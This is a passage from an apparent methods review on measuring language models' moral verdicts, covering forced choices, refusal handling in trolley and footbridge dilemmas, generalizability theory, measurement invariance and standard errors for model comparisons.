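Other kinds of neutral option give different results. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could flip a coin to choose between two patients but rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku did it most often, though much less than people. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, by contrast, compromise was the most common choice for people and for most models. Choosing a compromise is a moral judgment, so a researcher who offers only two options may record a model as taking a side when it judged neither option best.

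Asking each dilemma both with and without the option to abstain can help show whether forcing a choice created the result. If a model usually commits when it is free to abstain, and its forced verdicts match its free ones, then forcing probably did not create the result. If it usually abstains, its forced verdicts show how it answers when it has to choose. Huang's free-text answers do not show whether the models would have abstained, because the prompt told them that they had to decide.

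### Are reasoning models more utilitarian?

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that generates reasoning before its answer, gave "decisively more utilitarian" answers than GPT-4o, which does not. On the trolley problem, the answer was to pull the lever in 99.2% of o1-mini's replies and 41.5% of GPT-4o's. In the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people requires pushing someone off a bridge to their death, the answer was to push in 40.1% of o1-mini's replies and none of GPT-4o's. Pfeffer and colleagues asked whether smarter models might be more susceptible to the moral arithmetic of utilitarianism.

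They had used one wording for each dilemma. In the trolley prompt, they named the problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and requested only "Yes or No" and the number of people who would die. On March 5, 2026, Himmelreich sent the same prompts 1,000 times each to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. (OpenAI had retired o1-mini.) On March 14, Himmelreich tested four wordings with 100 runs each: the original, one with "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No", one with a description of the scenario, and one about whether the act was "morally permissible".

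The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers on March 14, with the percentage of non-answers in brackets where there were any.

| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed order | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 (2) |
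| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

On the trolley problem, the apparent difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappeared under two of the four wordings. Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o's low rate of "yes" answers came from safety refusals triggered by the request for advice, not from a commitment to a rule against killing.

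The results support the first half of this better than the second. The described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?", yet GPT-4o answered it every time, so a request for advice is not enough to trigger refusals. Naming the problem without describing it may have contributed, as may asking for the number of deaths, which the described version did not do. When asked "Should you pull the lever?" instead, GPT-4o nearly always answered, but it said "yes" only 38% of the time and "no" 59%, so its refusals were not simply replacing a consistent "yes".

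GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence in either direction. Himmelreich cites it as a non-reasoning model that gives utilitarian answers, but it also answered "yes" 91% of the time when the question was reversed so that "yes" meant *not* pulling the lever. With the reversed question, o3-mini's answers favoured pulling the lever in every run, o3's in 89% and GPT-4o's in 55%. GPT-4o's answers opposed pulling it in 1% of runs, and it gave no answer in the rest.

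The footbridge result partly held up. GPT-4o never recommended pushing under any wording, but when the prompt described the scene, o3-mini did so in 71% of runs and o3 in 43%. The original wording had hidden most of this difference because the reasoning models refused so often. GPT-4o-mini is again an exception. It called pushing permissible 92% of the time but almost never recommended it, and these two answers are compatible. The results cannot show that reasoning caused the difference, because they cover only two reasoning models, which also differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

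### GPT-4o's shift in nine days

Himmelreich sent the original trolley prompt to GPT-4o on March 5 and again on March 14. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30.3% to 14%, although OpenAI's service reported the same model version both times. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than three times the standard error for 100 runs and the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the first session. Himmelreich suspects a change to the safety filters or to the software that serves the model. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" that might have revealed such a change, but Himmelreich did not record it.

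Most of the shift came from GPT-4o answering less often, with non-answers rising from 49% to 69%. Among the replies that committed to an answer, "yes" made up 59% on the first date and 45% on the second, but only 31 of the later replies committed, so chance could explain the difference. The share was 57% in Pfeffer and colleagues' earlier data from the same model version. Across all replies, GPT-4o's rate of "yes" fell from 41.5% to 30.3% to 14% over the three rounds of data collection, without clear evidence that its preference between the two options had changed.

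The division of non-answers into types is less certain. Many of GPT-4o's replies began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length. To match the earlier study, Himmelreich counted these as engagement without a verdict, which gave a refusal rate of 13.7% on March 5. Counting every reply with refusal language as a refusal would have raised the rate to 43.6%. The rates of "yes" and "no" are the same either way, so researchers can still compare total rates of non-answers across studies that classify refusals differently.

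### Four ways to score non-answers

A researcher can drop non-answers, score them as a middle value, report them as a separate outcome, or calculate the range of results they allow. The table applies each method to Himmelreich's March 14 data for the original wording.

| Method | Trolley, GPT-4o | Trolley, o3 | Footbridge, GPT-4o | Footbridge, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 45% yes | 100% yes | 0% yes | 14% yes |
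| Score each as half a "yes" | 48.5% | 93% | 1.5% | 45% |
| Separate outcome (yes / no / none) | 14 / 17 / 69 | 86 / 0 / 14 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 2 / 12 / 86 |
| Worst-case bounds | 14–83% | 86–100% | 0–3% | 2–88% |

Dropping non-answers assumes that they would have split the same way as the answers, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". For o3-mini on the footbridge case, it means using 14 replies to represent the other 86. The answers that replaced those refusals depended on the prompt, so the refusals were not concealing a single verdict. When Himmelreich reversed the answer order, refusals fell from 86% to 52% and "no" rose from 12% to 46%, while "yes" stayed at 2%. When the prompt described the scene, the refusals disappeared and "yes" rose to 71%.

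Replacing missing answers with a middle value treats the model as undecided. This gives o3-mini a score of 45% on the footbridge dilemma, which suggests an almost even split, although the model endorsed pushing in only 2 of 100 runs. The method is safer when few answers are missing and the researcher checks whether other values change the result. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) used the midpoint for missing answers to a Swiss political questionnaire, after excluding models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. The 66 remaining models still clustered to the left of the Swiss parliament's average when Barmettler substituted other values.

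For most comparisons, the best starting point is to report non-answers as a separate outcome. Researchers then don't have to guess at a hidden verdict, and they can distinguish a change in how often a model answers from a change in what it answers, as in GPT-4o's shift over nine days. The drawback is that this gives two results instead of one (how often each model answers, and which side it takes when it does), and the second still describes only the runs that produced a verdict.

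### Worst-case bounds

Bounds show how much the missing answers could matter. The economist Charles Manski proposed the basic approach in 1989, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes it. Let $y$ be the share of all runs that give "yes", $m$ the share that give no answer, and $u$ the unknown share of those non-answers that would have been "yes". The full rate is then

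$$r = y + um, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

so it must lie between $y$ and $y + m$, and the width of the range equals the share of missing answers. For GPT-4o on the trolley problem, $y = 0.14$ and $m = 0.69$, which gives a range of 14 to 83%. For o3, the range is 86 to 100%. The ranges do not overlap, so o3 has the higher rate in these data whatever the missing answers would have been.

With 100 runs per model, chance alone could produce the three-point gap between the ranges. The 1,000 runs from March 5 are firmer evidence. Their ranges are 30.3 to 79.3% for GPT-4o and 87.2 to 100% for o3, so non-answers cannot account for the whole difference between these models under the original wording.

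Yet when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, both models said "yes" at least 97% of the time. When it described the scenario, GPT-4o said "yes" in every run, well above the upper bound of 83%. GPT-4o gave 17 "no" answers to the original wording and none to the described one, so the new wording must have changed verdicts as well as filling in missing answers. The bounds can't correct for changed verdicts because they allow for any possible set of missing answers to one form of the question but hold the recorded answers fixed.

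On the footbridge, by contrast, the ranges for GPT-4o and o3-mini overlap under the original wording, so those data cannot rank the two models. Under the described wording, neither model had any missing answers, and o3-mini said "yes" 71% of the time while GPT-4o never did. Researchers therefore need to calculate bounds separately for each wording and check whether the difference between the models persists.

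Bounds are most useful when a conclusion holds across their whole range. Barmettler asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums in four languages. Mistral Large voted "yes" on 17% of them in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. If every refusal had been a "no", its "yes" rate in Romansh would still have been about 48%, so refusals alone cannot explain the gap between the two languages.

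### Refusals that fall unevenly

Dropping non-answers is most misleading when models refuse different questions. Suppose two models have identical views on 100 dilemmas and would endorse the act in 50 of them. The first answers every question, so its endorsement rate is 50%. The second refuses to answer 30 of the 50 dilemmas where it would have endorsed the act, so it endorses the act in 20 of the 70 it answers, or 29%. If the researcher drops the refusals, the models' endorsement rates differ by 21 percentage points, even though the models agree on every dilemma.

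If the researcher instead drops those 30 dilemmas for both models, the first also endorses 20 of 70, and the false difference disappears. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) used both methods to check how much the political passages of 11 models varied with the language of the prompt. When a model refused on a given topic in a given language, one check removed only that model's data for that topic and language, and the other removed the data for all 11 models. Language remained the largest influence in both checks. But models declined to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they declined to argue for it, and three of the 11 models accounted for most of this imbalance.

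Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that refusals also varied with the topic and the user. In one experiment, each political question came after a short biography of the person asking. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion but only 4.5% of those about Gaza, while Llama 3.1 8B refused questions about Gaza most often, at 59%. If refusals were dropped, the two models' remaining answers would therefore cover different mixtures of topics. Haiku also refused 25.5% of the time when the biography described a conservative and 16.2% when it described a liberal.

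The form of the question can reverse which model refuses more. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, a 2026 study of abstention and bias, Gemma 2 9B abstained on 99.2% of direct yes-or-no questions and Llama 3.1 8B on none. When the models had to choose between two options in a dilemma, Gemma abstained 12.4% of the time and Llama 17.0%. Refusal rates can also depend on context. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's referendum questions when given a brief summary in German, but only 13% when given the full text.

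Restricting the analysis to questions that every model answered does not always correct for missing answers. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the questions with biographies. Its answers differed between liberal and conservative users by 1.06 points on a five-point scale across all the available data, and by 0.90 across matched questions only. The researchers judged that matching could not correct for the uneven gaps and excluded the model from that analysis. Even where matching works, the result applies only to the questions that the models answered, which may be the less contentious ones.

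## Splitting the variation into its sources

Sampling noise, wording and option order all affect a model's verdicts, so a researcher comparing two models needs to know how much of the variation comes from each. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, offers a way to measure this. The researcher asks every model about every dilemma several times in each combination of wording and option order, and estimates how much each source adds to the variation in the answers.

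### The parts of a score

Score each verdict 1 if the model endorses the act and 0 if it rejects it, or use a rating. When model $m$ judges dilemma $d$ in run $r$ of form $f$, its score is a sum:

$$X_{mdfr} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_d + \nu_f + \nu_{md} + \nu_{mf} + \nu_{df} + \nu_{mdf} + \varepsilon_{r}$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the average of all the scores. Each later term is a departure from what the simpler terms predict.

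| Term | What makes it vary |
|---|---|
| Model, $\nu_m$ | Some models endorse more acts than others across the board |
| Dilemma, $\nu_d$ | All models endorse some acts more than others |
| Form, $\nu_f$ | Some ways of asking raise endorsement for every model and dilemma |
| Model by dilemma, $\nu_{md}$ | Models differ in which acts they favour, whatever the form |
| Model by form, $\nu_{mf}$ | A form shifts one model more than another on all dilemmas |
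| Dilemma by form, $\nu_{df}$ | A form shifts one dilemma more than another for all models |
| Model by dilemma by form, $\nu_{mdf}$ | A form shifts one model on one dilemma in particular |
| Runs, $\varepsilon_r$ | The same model gives different verdicts on the same form |

Each term has a variance, written $\sigma^2$ with the matching subscript. The method assumes that the terms are independent, in which case their variances add up to the total variance.

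A researcher needs at least two runs of a form to tell the last two terms apart. For this reason, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), which applied the same method to language models that grade other models' answers, ran each judgment three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service that relayed the requests had stored the first reply and resent it. A researcher who missed this error would have concluded that the models almost never contradict themselves.

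### Why the model-by-dilemma interaction matters most

*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, a study of how people rate images, gives the example of two people who rate the same three pictures 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7. If these were two models' ratings of how acceptable three acts are, the second model would rate each act four points higher, but both models would rank the acts in the same order.

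*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) calculates the interaction for a score by subtracting the rater's average and the item's average from it, then adding back the overall average. For the first model's score on the first act, this gives 1 − 2 − 3 + 4 = 0. The other five scores also give zero, so the models differ only by a main effect. If the second model had instead rated the acts 7, 6, 5, the models would disagree about which acts are more acceptable. The second model's average would still be 6, but the interactions would be −1, 0, 1 for the first model and 1, 0, −1 for the second.

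The four-point difference in level could mean that the second model is morally more permissive, or only that it tends to choose high numbers. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is correct. A tendency to choose high numbers pushes every rating the same way, so it cannot reverse the order of the acts. For these reasons, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* treats differences between people's average ratings as ambiguous and counts only the interaction as evidence of individual taste. The ambiguity is probably worse for language models, because Meyer and colleagues traced much of the variation between models to response habits.

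In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including morality, five times each. The model-by-word interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% to 34.0% across scales. The morality ratings stood out for a substantial main effect of model, which means that some models gave higher ratings than others overall.

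Kriegmair and Wulff used one prompt per scale, so their interaction term includes any effect of that prompt on particular words. In the notation above, it combines $\nu_{md}$ with $\nu_{mdf}$. However, a model's own departures on the other 13 scales predicted its departures on the remaining scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' departures did. The scales had different prompts, so a single prompt is unlikely to have created the whole pattern.

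Response habits can still produce an interaction if the dilemmas are badly balanced, just as Llama 2's habit of answering "Case 1" looked like a preference for older people in the Moral Machine scenarios. Counterbalancing within each dilemma prevents this.

### How many forms and how many runs

The reliability coefficient estimates how much of the measured interaction would appear again with new forms and new runs. With $n_f$ forms and $n_r$ runs of each, it is

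$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{md}}{\sigma^2_{md} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mdf}}{n_f} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_r}{n_f\, n_r}}$$

It is 0 when the measured interaction is all noise and 1 when the interaction contains no noise. The other terms drop out because each shifts either all models together or one model's scores on all dilemmas together.

Suppose the variance is 0.04 for model by dilemma, 0.06 for the interaction of model by dilemma with form, and 0.10 for runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.04 means models typically depart from the shared pattern by 0.2 on a given dilemma. A model that gives its usual verdict about 89% of the time has a run variance of 0.10.

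| Forms | Runs of each | Calls per model and dilemma | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.80 |

In this example, reliability with a single form cannot exceed 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.40, however many runs the researcher adds, and ten runs already come close to that limit. Running ten forms once each takes the same number of calls as running one form ten times but nearly doubles the reliability, because each new form also supplies a new run.

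Huang reports values of 0.79 to 0.97 for a single form, but these measure how consistently one model orders the dilemmas, so the large differences between dilemmas count as signal.

A high coefficient shows that a pattern repeats, but the pattern may be a response habit. In Meyer and colleagues' tests, the models' answers had consistency coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96 when few or no items were reversed, but roughly zero when about half were.

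### When repeats are the better choice

Spreading a fixed number of calls over more equivalent forms never lowers the coefficient. Repeating the same form makes sense when equivalent forms are hard to produce, when the form hardly affects the answers, or when the researcher cares about only one form.

Forms can be expensive because people have to write them and check that they are equivalent. Suppose that preparing a form costs as much as $c$ complete runs through the dilemmas. The number of runs per form that gives the highest reliability for the money is then

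$$n_r = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2_r}{\sigma^2_{mdf}}}$$

With the variances above, $n_r \approx 1.3$ if a form takes no more resources than one run, so one run of each form is enough. If a form takes as many resources as 60 runs, ten runs of each form is best.

If the interaction with form is very small, new forms add little. When its variance is 0.001 instead of 0.06, ten runs of one form give a reliability of 0.78 and ten forms run once each give 0.80, so the researcher may as well repeat the existing form.

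A company that has settled on one prompt for its product may only want to know how two models differ under that prompt. The interaction with form is then part of the signal, which is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. One run gives a reliability of 0.50 and ten runs give 0.91. Lakey describes a similar change in psychology, where researchers first treated the interaction between people and test items as measurement error and later studied it as a feature of personality.

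### Noise and spread in value surveys

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether differences between models on value questions can be distinguished from noise. They asked 12 models ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, including how justifiable abortion and homosexuality are and whether most people can be trusted. Nine were open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

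Each question followed 30 different system prompts, which described the respondent in ten ways (such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen") and in three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. To measure sampling noise, Nguyen and Ahmad also ran one of these prompts ten times. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

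The numerator is the standard deviation of a model's answers across repeated runs plus the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to that question.

Noise exceeded the spread between models in 49 of 117 cases (42%) and was more than twice the spread in 14. The median ratio of noise to spread was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for the Arabic-language model AceGPT on abortion. Refusals left the ratio undefined in three further cases. More capable models were not always steadier. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, on two for GPT-4o-mini and on none for the small Qwen2.5 3B. Changing the tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on a widely used map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

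These figures are good evidence that a single answer is often a poor measure of how a model differs from others. They do not show that the models are indistinguishable, because Nguyen and Ahmad say their threshold applies to "a single administration of the instrument", and the formula compares the noise in one answer with the spread of averages.

On a question about national priorities, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers had a standard deviation of 1.04 across the 30 prompts, while the models' averages had a standard deviation of 0.67, a ratio of 1.57. If the prompts are an independent sample of equivalent forms, the standard error of Claude's average is 1.04 / √30 = 0.19, less than a third of the spread between the models' averages. Averaging over 30 forms divides the noise by about 5.5, which would bring every ratio in the study below 1 except the largest, which would be almost exactly 1.

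This calculation understates the standard error because the prompts come in only three tones. If tone caused all the variation, Claude's average would be based on three independent forms, and its standard error would be at least 0.6, nearly as large as the spread.

The spread between models also contains noise, because each model's average retains some error. This makes the models look further apart than they are and the ratio look too low. A standard deviation based on 12 models is also uncertain by about a fifth, so when the ratio is 0.9 or 1.1, the true value could be on either side of 1. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this uncertainty. They also add the two standard deviations, which gives the largest possible total and so raises the ratio. Adding the variances instead, as one would for independent errors, leaves roughly three-quarters of the 49 cases above 1.

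A low ratio can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57 on homosexuality because the models' averages were far apart, but it changed its original answer under 25 of the 29 alternative prompts. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since the 30 prompts are not all equivalent. An average person and a world citizen might well differ on national pride, for instance. The prompts also all ask the model to answer as a human being, so its answers may reflect how it portrays people more than what it would say for itself.

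### How the shares differ between tasks

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a much smaller role for wording. Three models judged whether 141 AI responses were safe, a task close to giving a moral verdict. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, differences between the responses for 20.8%, the judge-by-response interaction for 16.7%, the judge-by-wording interaction for 12.4%, and wording alone for less than 0.5%.

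The last two figures are easy to confuse. Rewording the instructions barely changed the judges' overall average, but it shifted some judges more than others, and this uneven shift is what distorts a comparison between them. The shares of variance apply to an average over many responses and runs, not to single verdicts. Run-to-run noise, for example, contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average but was large for individual responses.

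Messing's second example was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Adding more wordings would help little in a case like this. But Messing had excluded a fifth wording because it omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and many of the replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. A single faulty wording can therefore dominate the results, which is a reason to check wordings before adding more.

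*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, uses simulated data in which three models rate 120 pieces of writing by language learners. Each model uses four prompts and five runs. Repeated runs of the same model and prompt agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, but reliability fell to 0.74 once Kishore allowed for other prompts and models. Differences between the pieces of writing made up 67.5% of the variance. The model-by-writing interaction made up 9.5%, runs 6.7%, models 4.8%, the model-by-writing-by-prompt interaction 4.5%, and prompts alone 3.3%.

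Kishore wants to score the writing and so counts disagreement between models as error, but in a study of how the models differ, the same 9.5% is the signal. Putting Kishore's shares into the formula above gives a reliability of 0.46 for one prompt run once, 0.62 for one prompt run five times and 0.81 for five prompts run once each. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation, so these results illustrate the method but don't show how real models behave. Such estimates can also be imprecise. With only three models, the estimated variance between models was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.14.

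In studies of real models, each source's share of the variation differs considerably by task. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) asked nine models to answer 497 prompts five times each. The interaction between model and prompt explained 24% of the variation in how useful the answers were, run-to-run noise 25%, and the model main effect 7.4%. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in originality but 4.2% in fluency.

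No fixed number of forms and runs therefore suits every study. Messing recommends estimating the variances in a small pilot. For moral verdicts, that would mean running several forms at least twice each on a sample of the dilemmas. Kishore suggests using six to ten checked wordings to make the estimates more stable.

### When the same score means the same thing

Even a reliable score may mean different things for different models. A measure has *measurement invariance* if respondents with the same underlying attitude have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, cites Meredith's 1993 definition. With the groups replaced by models and the attitude by a stance $\theta$, it becomes

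$$F(X \mid \theta, \text{model}) = F(X \mid \theta)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the score $X$. In other words, once the stance is known, knowing which model gave the score adds nothing.

Suppose a model's average rating is $a + b\theta$, where $a$ shifts the ratings up or down and $b$ stretches or compresses them. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two models, their raw ratings are comparable. If only $b$ is the same, a condition called *metric invariance*, a rating of 6 may mean different things for the two models, but a two-point gap between dilemmas means the same thing. If $b$ differs too, the gaps are not comparable, but the order of the dilemmas still is, as long as $b$ is positive for both models.

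A difference in $b$ can create an interaction between models that have the same stances. Suppose one model rates the acts in three dilemmas 1, 5 and 9, and another rates them 4, 5 and 6. Both models average 5 and rank the acts in the same order, but the interactions are −1.5, 0 and 1.5 for the first model and 1.5, 0 and −1.5 for the second. A model-by-dilemma interaction is therefore stronger evidence of differing judgment when the models also rank the acts differently.

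Models differ in how they use rating scales. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares models with people on survey questions. People chose the most extreme answers 27.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 mini did so 2.4% of the time, and some specialised "decision models" reached 19.6%. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of three models in which the tendency to agree was as large as 1.5 points on the rating scale.

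Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, notes that a well-known index of human values lacks invariance across countries, and that the index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects strict versions of the requirement. If even established human surveys lack invariance, it makes sense to prefer comparisons that depend on it less.

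*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Baihan Lin, 2026) shows that models can rank people about equally well but differ widely in how high they score them. Lin combined 11 models with different wordings and scoring methods to make 880 raters, which assessed 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Typical versions of two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking people by whether they had depression, but one would flag 24 out of 100 people and the other would flag 80.

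At the usual cut-off, two reasonably accurate raters disagreed on an average of 40% of people. Lin then had raters of similar accuracy each select the same number of people, so that only their rankings mattered, and disagreement fell to 18%. But form effects remained, as reversing the meaning of the answer letters changed 21% of these selections, almost as many as switching to a different model (25%). Researchers therefore need to average over forms before comparing how two models rank the dilemmas.

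*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) avoided comparing raw ratings because people and models each use rating scales in their own way. It assessed 16 models' ratings of school lessons with Kendall's tau, which is based on whether two raters put each pair of items in the same order. When there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For example, ratings of 1, 5, 9 and 4, 5, 6 give a tau of 1, while 1, 2, 3 and 7, 6, 5 give −1.

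Tau ignores real differences in overall approval. If one model approves of every killing in a set of dilemmas and another approves of none, but both rank the killings in the same order, tau will be 1. Tau can also be low because of noise, which easily reorders dilemmas on which a model's stances are nearly equal. A null comparison shows how much of the reordering is due to noise.

Researchers can also ask models to rank acts directly, for example by asking which of two acts is worse. Anand's work on graders suggests that this can help. When a single grader rated answers to MT-Bench, a common set of test questions, reliability could not exceed 0.60 to 0.80, depending on which graders Anand considered, even with more questions. When graders chose between two answers instead, the limit rose to 0.986. But an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second,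 so researchers have to present every pair in both orders. This is especially important for moral comparisons, since presentation order changed most of the rankings that Wasson and colleagues tested.

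## Testing whether two models differ

Averaging over forms and runs makes an estimated stance more precise, but some error remains, so the estimates for two models with identical stances will usually differ slightly. A statistical test compares the measured difference with the differences that error alone would produce.

### Comparing models dilemma by dilemma

The obvious comparison is between two overall averages, such as one model endorsing the act in 54% of its answers and another in 49%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied established methods from experimental statistics to tests of language models, and recommends subtracting the models' scores on each question first. Let $d_i$ be model A's endorsement rate on dilemma $i$ minus model B's. Over $N$ dilemmas, the average difference and its standard error (the typical size of the error in it) are

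$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

Pairing doesn't change the average difference, but it usually reduces the standard error. Some acts are easier for every model to endorse, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each dilemma removes this shared variation. If two models' scores vary equally across dilemmas and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, apparently because of an arithmetic error, since Miller's formula gives one half.) If the true difference is zero, a measured difference of more than about two standard errors occurs about 5% of the time.

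When each model gives one verdict per dilemma, only the dilemmas on which the verdicts differ affect a test of the average difference. Suppose there are 20 of these, and A endorses the act in 15 and B in the other five. Dividing the difference between the counts by the square root of their sum gives 10/√20, or about 2.2 standard errors. If the counts were 10 and 10, the result would be zero, even though the models would still disagree on 20 dilemmas. The test therefore misses disagreements that cancel out. To find those, researchers have to test dilemmas individually or test whether the excess in the disagreement identity is greater than zero.

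### What counts as an independent observation

A study that collects 20 replies from each model on each of 50 dilemmas has 1,000 pairs of replies, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the models happen to differ on one dilemma, all 20 pairs for that dilemma will reflect it. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each dilemma before squaring them:

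$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_j (d_{cj} - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of pairs and $d_{cj}$ is the difference in the $j$th pair for dilemma $c$. When every dilemma has the same number of replies, this is almost the same as averaging the replies to each dilemma and putting the averages into the first formula.

Suppose the true gap between two models varies across dilemmas with a variance of 0.09, and randomness in a single pair of replies adds 0.20. Treating the 1,000 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.017, but the correct figure is 0.045. An average difference of 0.05 would look like strong evidence with the first figure, at 2.9 standard errors, but is unremarkable with the second, at 1.1. Miller found a similar discrepancy on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the clustered standard error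 was three times the ordinary one.

Using the same forms for every dilemma creates another kind of dependence. If one form makes model A more lenient on every dilemma, adding dilemmas will not average out the shift, and standard errors clustered by dilemma will not account for it. Researchers need more forms, or a balanced set in which such shifts cancel.

Short lists of dilemmas cause a further problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for comparing models that includes one alternative, a permutation test. If two models are interchangeable, reversing the sign of any dilemma's difference gives an equally likely result. The program reverses signs at random and counts how often the average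 is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five dilemmas there are only 32 patterns of signs, so even five differences in the same direction give a p-value of 2/32, or 6%. A study therefore needs at least six dilemmas for this test to reach the 5% level.

### Question noise and answer noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of the difference between two models into two parts:

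$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[A-B]\big)}_{\text{question noise, } \sigma^2_q} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A-B]\big)}_{\text{answer noise, } \sigma^2_a}$$

Question noise arises because the true gap differs from one question $x$ to the next, so another set of questions would give another average. Answer noise arises because the models answer the same question differently from run to run. With $K$ runs per dilemma, the standard error is

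$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_a/K}{N}}$$

In the example above, $\sigma^2_q$ is 0.09 and $\sigma^2_a$ is 0.20. For 50 dilemmas, the standard error is 0.076 with one run per dilemma and 0.045 with 20, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.042.

Wang measured how much pairing and averaging help on tests with right answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In a comparison of two training runs on a set of 500 software tasks, pairing alone gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors. Also averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

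Averaging repeated runs worked well in Wang's data because answer noise usually exceeded question noise. Models with similar overall scores tend to fail on the same questions, so the gap between them varies little from question to question. Extra runs may help less with moral dilemmas, because if two models disagree about which acts are acceptable, the gap varies a lot from one dilemma to another.

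The measured gaps still contain some answer noise, so researchers also need to subtract its expected contribution when estimating question noise, as Wang does. On a mathematics test with five answers per question, skipping this step produced a typical error of 70% in the estimate. In a moral study, skipping it would make two identical models appear to favour different acts.

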